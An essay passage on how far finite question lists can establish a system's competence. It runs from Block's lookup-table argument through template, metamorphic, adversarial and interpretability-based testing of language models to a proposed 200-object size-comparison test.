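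Block described how such a machine might hold an hour-long conversation. A team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation of that length in which one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and continues in the same way.

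The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Even if the games are brilliant, they aren't evidence of the player's own skill.

Block wanted to refute the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He treated this view as a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a counterexample only had to be logically possible, and the size of his table didn't trouble him. If an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

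Unlike Block, McKinstry's critics objected that a stored list would have gaps. Block's table has none. It would handle the egg yolk as well as Aunt Bertha does, so it would not be brittle, and it would satisfy someone who only wanted sensible answers. Block's argument matters to people who want to know how a system produces its answers, which they could not find out even by asking it every question in the question space.

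### Could the table exist, and would it be mere lookup?

McDermott argues that people accept Block's example too easily because they do not think about how large the table would be. His figure of 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ covers only the interrogator's first message. A conversation with 50 exchanges would need about (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ = 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ entries. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which seems to be a slip.)

Block suggests ways to make the table smaller. The conversation could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, or the machine could imitate a bored person who often ignores what the other person says. He admits that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size, though perhaps for long enough to imitate human conversation. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how to shrink the table significantly without solving the hard problems of artificial intelligence. He adds that a program that solved them would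 no longer be a trivial machine.

A table for McKinstry's test would be much smaller, because each question stands alone, with no earlier conversation to remember. Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) describes a calculation of how much information space and time can hold, which implies that a machine relying on memorised answers could pass a Turing test of at most a few seconds. Typing "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" takes about that long. Physics may therefore rule out Aunt Bertha's table but not one for very short questions, although people would still have to find a way to fill it.

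McDermott's other objection is that a complete table might not be mere lookup. He supposes that a computer program could model a person's mind well enough to converse for an hour. Programmers routinely use software that speeds up a program by working out some results in advance. McDermott imagines applying this technique to every possible first message, storing both the reply and what the program has learned from the exchange. The software then does the same for every possible second message, and so on until the hour is up, which produces the equivalent of Block's table.

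None of these steps changes the program's answers. McDermott argues that there is no plausible step at which the program stops being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program has a mind, nobody can simply assume that the table lacks one.

This argument is not decisive. A man who loses one hair at a time eventually goes bald, although no single hair makes the difference. McDermott also refuses to count a table written by actors, because it would only pass on what the actors had thought. But working out every reply in advance seems to involve running the model on every message, so his own table might also just record earlier thinking. He calls the process of building the table mindless, which leaves open whether that process includes running the model.

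The size store, the program that looks up two widths and compares them, could be converted in the same way. Someone could run it on all 999,000 questions about 1,000 objects and save the answers in a table. The table would give the same answers as the store, so it would be right about the egg yolk because the store was. They would differ only when something changed. Correcting the egg yolk's width in the store could change up to 1,998 of its answers, while the table would keep all the old ones.

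### The case for a few unexpected questions

A system that is only logically possible is a poor reason to distrust a test in practice. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted in 2004), Daniel Dennett defends Turing's test by assuming that nothing could pass it without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He calls this the *quick-probe assumption*. If it is true, an interrogator needs only a few unexpected questions, because a system could not answer them without much wider abilities.

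Dennett compares this to a quick test of whether a city is great, such as checking for a symphony orchestra and a good art museum. These alone do not make a city great, but a town rarely has both without having much else. According to Oscar Firschein's (1986) summary in *Turing Tests*, Dennett concludes that Turing's original, unrestricted test is strong enough if people use it well, but that weakened versions are common.

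Descartes calls reason "a universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test*). He argues that a machine would need a separate part for each situation and in practice could never have enough of them. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argues that the right questions can probe the network of associations a person builds up over a lifetime, and that no computer could pass a rigorous Turing test unless it had experienced the world as people do.

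Shieber accepts Block's logical point, since even monkeys hitting keys at random could pass a test by luck. But if the interrogator samples questions at random and the system answers most of them well, the chance that it is generally incompetent falls very quickly as the number of questions grows. Shieber also assumes that the storage the machine needs does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. This assumption excludes Aunt Bertha's table, and it is easy to accept because no real machine could have that much storage. Together, the sampling argument and the storage assumption give good reason to trust a long, unrestricted conversation as evidence of general competence.

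They give much less reason to trust a list that the system's developers have seen. All the answers to the mindpixel file would fit in 10 kilobytes, at one bit per answer, and the questions would add a few megabytes if they average about 40 characters. A developer could therefore store the whole list in a system that has too little storage for every possible question.

*The flawed Turing test* compares testing a system with predictable questions to a school inspection in which the questions hardly vary. The pupils do brilliantly on prime numbers and Mozart, but the inspector then learns that they have studied little else for three years. They have some ability, but the inspector cannot tell how good their general education is.

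Even unexpected questions can be too easy. The sun rule got five of the six new variants right, and Turney's program, using only counts of web pages, rated "Flugly" much as French expected people to. Dennett's assumption is more convincing for an open conversation than for McKinstry's test, which doesn't let the interrogator ask for reasons or follow up on a strange answer.

### When 999 questions are enough

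A finite list can cover a much larger set of questions if the tester already knows something about the system. Suppose the tester knows that all its answers about 1,000 objects of different sizes follow a single order, but does not know whether that order is correct. The tester then only needs to ask whether each object is bigger than the next smaller one, which takes 999 questions. Those answers determine all the others, so 999 right answers prove that the system would answer all 999,000 questions correctly.

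None of the 999 questions can be left out. If a hand and a liver are neighbours in the true order, a system could swap just those two and still be right about every other pair. The 1,000 objects form 499,500 pairs, so a list of 499,499 of them could miss a mistake that the 999 questions would catch.

The shorter list would contain only the closest comparisons. It would leave out "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" because many objects are between the two in size. The answers to the closest comparisons are also the hardest to establish. People's hands and livers vary in size, for example, so the tester would have to specify whose hand and whose liver.

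The task is harder if the tester wants to discover the system's order, perhaps to find all its mistakes. There are 1000! = 1,000 × 999 × ... × 1 possible orders. At best, each yes/no answer rules out half of those that remain, so k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. The tester therefore needs

2ᵏ ≥ 1000!, so k ≥ log₂(1000!) ≈ 8,529.4

which means that any method that works for every possible order must sometimes use at least 8,530 questions.

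A simple method comes close to this minimum. The tester adds the objects to the order one at a time, comparing each new object with the one in the middle of the order to find which half it belongs in. The tester then does the same within that half, and so on until only one place is left. For 1,000 objects, this takes at most 8,977 questions.

The method works only because the tester can choose each question after seeing the previous answers. With a fixed list, any two objects the tester did not compare might be neighbours in the system's order, and then no other answer would show which came first. A fixed list would have to include all 499,500 pairs to reveal the system's order in every possible case.

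If the tester cannot assume that the answers follow a single order, right answers about some pairs prove nothing about the rest. The tester must then ask about every pair, and in both directions unless reversing the question is guaranteed to reverse the answer.

| What the tester knows about the system | What the tester wants to do | Questions needed for 1,000 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Its answers follow a single order | Check whether the order is correct | 999 |
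| Its answers follow a single order | Discover the order, choosing questions as the answers come in | At least 8,530 in the worst case |
| Its answers follow a single order | Discover the order with a fixed list | 499,500 |
| Reversing a question always reverses its answer | Check every answer | 499,500 |
| Nothing about its consistency | Check every answer | 999,000 |

Even the last row holds only if the system always gives the same answer to the same question, and many language models do not. The row also covers only one wording. So how much a list covers depends on both its length and what the tester already knows about the system.

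### What could justify such an assumption for a language model?

A short test can be enough for the size store because the tester can read the program and see that all its answers come from one set of numbers. A short exam can work for people because human mistakes follow familiar patterns. Neither reason applies to a language model, because its developers do not write its rules by hand and its mistakes may differ from people's.

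A tester could check the model's answers for consistency, but the models in the earlier experiments with dates all contradicted themselves to some extent. Newer models may do better. Even so, the proof from 999 comparisons works only if there are no cycles, and a sample can only show that they are rare. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three of the 1,000 objects. If a tester drew 299 of these groups at random and found no cycles, the rate of cycles would probably be below 1 percent, which could still mean more than 1.6 million cycles.

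Shieber's assumption about storage does not help here either. A model with 32 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has about 512 billion bits. The answers to all 999,000 questions would take up about one million bits, so limited space would not force the model to learn sizes instead. It could not store separate answers to the 10⁴⁹ joined comparisons, but it still would not have to learn sizes, because it could combine many rules like the sun rule, which takes up even less space than the size store.

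Better evidence could come from inside the model, if researchers found that it represents each object's size in one place and uses that representation in every comparison. They could test this by altering its representation of an egg yolk's size and checking whether all the answers about egg yolks changed to match. They would also have to show that nothing else affects the answers. This could be difficult, because Lehmann and colleagues found that the order of the names often swayed smaller models even when their numerical estimates were good.

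The language model could also pass each comparison to a separate program that works like the size store. The program's answers would be consistent by design, and the tester could check its 1,000 widths directly. The tester would still need to check whether the model always uses the program and gives it the right two objects, even when someone writes "the yellow part of an egg" instead of "an egg yolk".

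## Which tests reach beyond a fixed list?

Testers can go beyond a fixed list by writing a rule that produces questions. For example, with 200 objects and their widths, the pattern "Is X bigger than Y?" gives 39,800 questions, and a program can answer each one by comparing two widths. Testers can also look for contradictions, use each failure to choose the next question, or examine the model itself.

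### Questions from templates

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which borrows its approach from software testing. The tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation. For each ability, the tester writes sentences with gaps, such as "I didn't ___ the ___", and a list of words for each gap. The tool then generates a sentence for every combination of those words.

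Some CheckList tests have a known right answer. Others change a detail that should not matter, such as the city named in a complaint to an airline. A third kind makes a change that should have a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message should not make a program rate it as more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive or negative. The programs got 90 to 100% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" wrong. A version of BERT got 85% of these sentences wrong, although it correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences containing a negation in its standard test.

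They also tested a version of RoBERTa that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. It scored 91.3% on the standard test but failed every pair like "Are tigers heavier than insects?" and "What is heavier, insects or tigers?", which have the same meaning, and every pair like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which have different meanings. All the pairs from one template have the same structure, so hundreds of failures may have a single cause, and hundreds of right answers are little evidence of how the model would handle questions with a different structure.

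The method takes little time. In a session of about five hours, a Microsoft team wrote roughly 30 tests and found many new faults in a product it had already tested extensively. In another experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a version of BERT. Those without help found an average of 2.2 faults that they considered worth investigating. Those with a list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The templates greatly increased the number of test questions, but most of the improvement seems to have come from the list of abilities. CheckList still misses any fault that nobody thinks to write a test for.

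Newer generators produce fresh problems for each test run. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) cover 44 kinds of task, from arithmetic to Sudoku, and use a program to work out every correct answer. They aim for more than 10¹⁵ possible problems per task. Even if a model had trained on 10¹² of them, the chance that it had seen a randomly drawn problem would be at most 1 in 1,000. But they put two of the tasks at just over 10¹² problems, and a model that had trained on that many problems from either one could have seen most of them.

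Among the 101 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hardest tasks and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 27%, though newer models may do much better. Fresh problems prevent a model from relying on remembered answers, but it can still use shortcuts such as the sun rule. This kind of test also requires a program that can compute the answers, so it doesn't suit questions such as whether chairs are edible, which no simple calculation can answer.

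*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) extends generated questions to subjects such as finance. To check for memorisation, the researchers hid one wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked the model to guess it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much less often on the generated questions than on existing tests. The models had probably memorised some of the older questions, although the wrong options in those tests may also be easier to guess.

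### Checking answers against one another

Reversing a comparison can reveal an error without an answer key. This is an example of *metamorphic testing*, a software engineering method that dates from 1998. The tester needs a *metamorphic relation*, a rule connecting the outputs for related inputs. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same output for x and −x. If the outputs differ, the tester can tell that the program has a fault without knowing the correct square.

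In symbols, if f is the program and x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, a metamorphic relation has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, ..., xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), ..., f(xₙ))

Rᵢ describes how the inputs are related, and Rₒ describes how the outputs must then be related. In a reversed comparison, the second question swaps the two objects in the first (Rᵢ). If the objects differ in size, one answer must be "yes" and the other "no" (Rₒ).

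Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such relations from earlier research. They tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using about 560,000 groups of related inputs. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of groups. The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. In many of the others, the change had altered the question too much, as when a deliberate misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile.

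They also checked the models' answers to the original questions against an answer key. The original answer was wrong in about 37% of groups, but the models violated the relation in only about a quarter of those. A model that gets a question wrong often gives a similar wrong answer to the variant, so the two answers agree. In another 11% of groups, the original answer was right but the models violated the relation, which exposed a problem the key had missed, probably in the answer to the variant.

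This method avoids the work of writing an answer key, but someone has to sort real faults from false alarms. The three models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the software behind the experiment, still describes metamorphic testing as underexplored for language models.

### Searching for failures

In *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) turned the search for failures into a game. Players wrote yes/no questions to fool a version of RoBERTa. They earned five points for each question that fooled it, plus four for using a suggested topic and four for a suggested phrase, such as "larger than". Other players checked the questions. The researchers retrained the model five times during the game so players could not keep using the same trick.

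Players wrote 144,682 questions, and the researchers kept 14,343, at an average cost of 17 cents each. The best model they tested, Unicorn-11B, scored 70.2% overall but only 63.1% on size comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. People scored 94.1% by majority vote. The answer key also has mistakes, such as marking "Electrons are smaller than mesons" as false, although an electron is lighter than any meson and has no measurable size.

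*Dynabench* is a website where people try to fool current models and others check the results. Attempts to fool the models succeeded 33 to 44% of the time on the first four tasks (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). Each checked example in an earlier collection that used the same approach cost about a dollar, compared with 50 to 64 cents for two ordinary collections. The cost per example is likely to rise as models improve, because more attempts will fail.

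Neither the game nor the website measures how often a model fails on ordinary questions. Suppose two models each get 500 of 10,000 questions wrong, with no errors in common. If a tester keeps only the 500 questions that the first model got wrong, the first model will score 0% on them and the second 100%, although both are 95% accurate on the full set.

Real tests show a milder form of this effect. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that questions designed to fool one model lowered most models' scores, but that model's disproportionately. In the CommonsenseQA game, retraining RoBERTa led players to write harder questions, and the best models' accuracy on new questions fell from 74% to 66%. When the game's designers began telling players which of their questions had failed the checks, Unicorn-11B's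 accuracy rose from 66% to almost 70%. The scores therefore depended on the game's rules as well as on the models' abilities.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that such tests guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities that researchers want to measure. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that unnatural questions are a risk. They suggest writing questions against several models, keeping the older questions and adding ordinary ones, but admit that nobody can include models that do not exist yet. Still, one valid question that a model gets wrong proves that the model can fail.

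Programs can now do much of the searching for a model's errors. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) presents SEA, which searches a large collection of facts for ones that a model gets wrong, within a fixed budget. SEA found 26.7% more errors than AutoBencher, an earlier program, at about a ninth of the cost per error. But its results depend on its starting questions, so it may never find some kinds of failure.

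Automatic searches can also count a correct reply as a failure if the program writes an ambiguous question or records the wrong answer to it. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search that tries to avoid this by using only questions with verifiable answers and checking them with other software.

### Choosing each question after the last answer

In Turing's original test, the interrogator can follow up on any answer. His 1950 paper imagines a witness who has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Both suggestions are variants of the original line, and the witness can't reject the second for the same reason as the first.

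Follow-up questions can also locate an error quickly. Suppose a system orders 199 objects correctly but has the wrong width for an egg yolk. The tester can halve the order with each question, as before, and needs at most eight questions to find exactly where the system places the egg yolk. A fixed list would need all 199 comparisons.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) automates a similar process for agents, which combine a language model with software that manages its work. When an agent fails, the program uses an explanation of the error to create new tasks, then runs the agent on them to see whether the error recurs. It collected 1,244 failures with explanations in an evaluation of 22 agent configurations.

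The main drawback is that when two systems answer different questions, their scores can't be used to tell which is better. The tester also can't use the rule of 3/N to put an upper bound on the error rate, because that rule requires a random sample. An interrogator who never mentions eggs will not discover that the system is wrong about egg yolks, however good the follow-up questions are.

### Looking inside the model

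A language model computes long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, for each word or part of a word in a text. Researchers can test whether a simple formula recovers a quantity from these lists. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), such a formula predicted the logarithms of numbers from the hidden states of Mistral-7B. It explained more than 99.8% of the variation when the numbers, written in ordinary or scientific notation, appeared in a narrow range of artificial prompts. It did much worse on numbers from real scientific papers.

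On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 100 are as far apart as 100 and 1,000. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that distances on this scale explain 55 to 63% of the variation in how much a model's representations of two numbers differ. The number of digits explains only 8 to 15%, so the models represent more than a number's length.

A model may contain information that it doesn't use to answer, so the stronger test is to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) presents evidence that a Qwen model uses a simple representation of magnitude when it compares two numbers.

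According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), models use different rules of thumb for numbers and units. These can conflict when a model compares 90 centimetres with 2 metres, because the first quantity has the larger number and the second has the larger unit. A model that weighs number and unit separately could get the comparison wrong even if it handles each sensibly.

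A question about the sun and a foot contains no numbers, so the model has to supply the sizes. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) proposes that models store properties such as people's birth years in a similarly simple form, and *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) argues that models use this form to compare them. But the 2026 paper on units concludes from earlier research that numerical information in hidden states only sometimes affects models' behaviour. That fits with Lehmann and colleagues' finding that models often contradict their own numbers.

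This is encouraging evidence that models can compare magnitudes instead of relying only on shortcuts, but it does not come close to showing that one stored size for an egg yolk determines every answer about egg yolks. The work also requires specialist skills and access to the model's internal values, so outside researchers can usually study only models they can download.

### A case where random checks are enough

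For some programs, a few hundred random checks can establish that nearly all outputs are right, no matter how many inputs are possible. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed this in a 1993 paper on *self-testing*, in which a tester checks a program mainly by comparing the program's outputs with one another.

Suppose that the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to m − 1, and that addition starts again from 0 after m − 1, like the hours on a clock. A function f on these numbers is *linear* if

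f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for every x and y. Multiplying by 7 is linear, because 7x + 7y = 7(x + y). To test a program P, the tester picks x and y at random, runs P on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two outputs add up to the third.

Let δ be the probability that P fails this check. If δ is small, P must agree with some linear function on nearly every input. To see why, fix an input x and let every possible y "vote" for what P(x) should be. The vote of y is

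P(x + y) − P(y)

Let g(x) be the value with the most votes. If δ is below 1/6, g can be proved linear. P also rarely differs from g. When P(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the votes are for something other than P(x). Each of those votes corresponds to a failed check, so at least half of the checks that use that x fail. If P differs from g on a share s of the inputs, then δ is at least s/2, so s is at most 2δ.

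If P passes 299 random checks in a row, δ is probably below 1%, in which case P agrees with a linear function on at least 98% of inputs. This takes only 897 runs of P, whether there are a thousand possible inputs or 10¹⁰⁰.

The check does not show which linear function P computes. A program that always outputs 0 passes every time, since 0 + 0 = 0. Similarly, a system's answers can all be consistent with each other and all be wrong. To check that P multiplies by 7, the tester can pick a random x and see whether P(x + 1) − P(x) is 7. If P agrees with a different linear function on 98% of inputs, it will pass this second check at most 4% of the time.

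The same idea can correct the remaining errors. To find 7x, the user picks a random r and calculates P(x + r) − P(r). If P is wrong on 2% of inputs, this gives the right answer at least 96% of the time, even if P(x) is wrong. Repeating it with other values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains that the user can choose how reliable the test and the correction should be.

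This works because x + r is a random input whatever x is, so the tester can check the output for any input against the outputs for random ones. Ordinary questions lack this structure, because the tester cannot add a random question to "Is the sun bigger than an egg yolk?" and recover the right answer from the replies.

The nearest equivalent for sizes is transitivity, which is much weaker. A third object settles a comparison only if its size is between the other two, so no third object can reveal that a system has swapped two objects that are next to each other in size order, such as a hand and a liver. A question such as "Is murder sometimes justifiable?" has even fewer logical links to other questions.

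### A test with 200 objects

One test of size comparisons can combine several of these methods. The tester first chooses 200 objects, from a poppy seed to a giant star, and looks up their widths. Each object is at least 10% wider than the one before it, so small measurement errors do not affect the answer key. The list can include my hand or my liver but not both, because their widths are too similar. Half the stars come from a catalogue of stars near the sun and half are visible to the naked eye, so the list includes plenty of stars both smaller and larger than the sun.

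The test has four parts:

- 300 random pairs of objects, with the two objects in random order
- the same 300 pairs in reverse order
- 100 random triples, asking whether A is bigger than B, B bigger than C, and C bigger than A
- rewordings of 200 of the random pairs, such as "Does the sun measure more across than my foot?"

That makes 1,100 questions. The tester marks the random pairs with the answer key and checks the other parts only for contradictions.

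Suppose four faulty programs take the test. The first has no stored answers, so it guesses. The second stores the correct answer for every pair, but in only one order, and it ignores word order when it matches a question to a stored one. The third is the sun rule, which answers "yes" if the sun comes first and "no" otherwise. The fourth is a size store that lists the egg yolk's width as 35 centimetres instead of 3.5, and twenty of the other objects have widths between those two figures.

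| Fault | Random pairs | Reversed pairs | Triples | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | About half wrong | Half contradictory | A quarter form cycles | Half of answers change |
| Matching by wording | About half wrong | All contradictory | A quarter form cycles | Almost no change |
| One-sided rule | About half wrong | Nearly all contradictory | Nearly all form cycles | No change |
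| One wrong size | 26% chance of any error | No contradictions | No cycles | No change |

The random pairs alone show that the first three programs are faulty, and the other parts help identify the fault. For example, only the guessing program often changes its answer when the tester rewords a question.

The wrong size is much harder to find, because it affects only 20 of the 19,900 possible pairs. If the tester also marks the triples with the answer key, the chance of catching it rises from 26% to about 45%. It is better to add 199 questions that compare each object with the next larger one. The program will then wrongly answer that the egg yolk is bigger than its larger neighbour. An error too small to move an object past its neighbour would go undetected, but it would not change any of the 39,800 answers.

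Although the rewordings expose only the guessing program, they would also catch an answer table that held all 39,800 questions in their standard wording. That table would pass every other part of the test, including the 199 extra questions, but it would have no answer to "Does the sun measure more across than my foot?"
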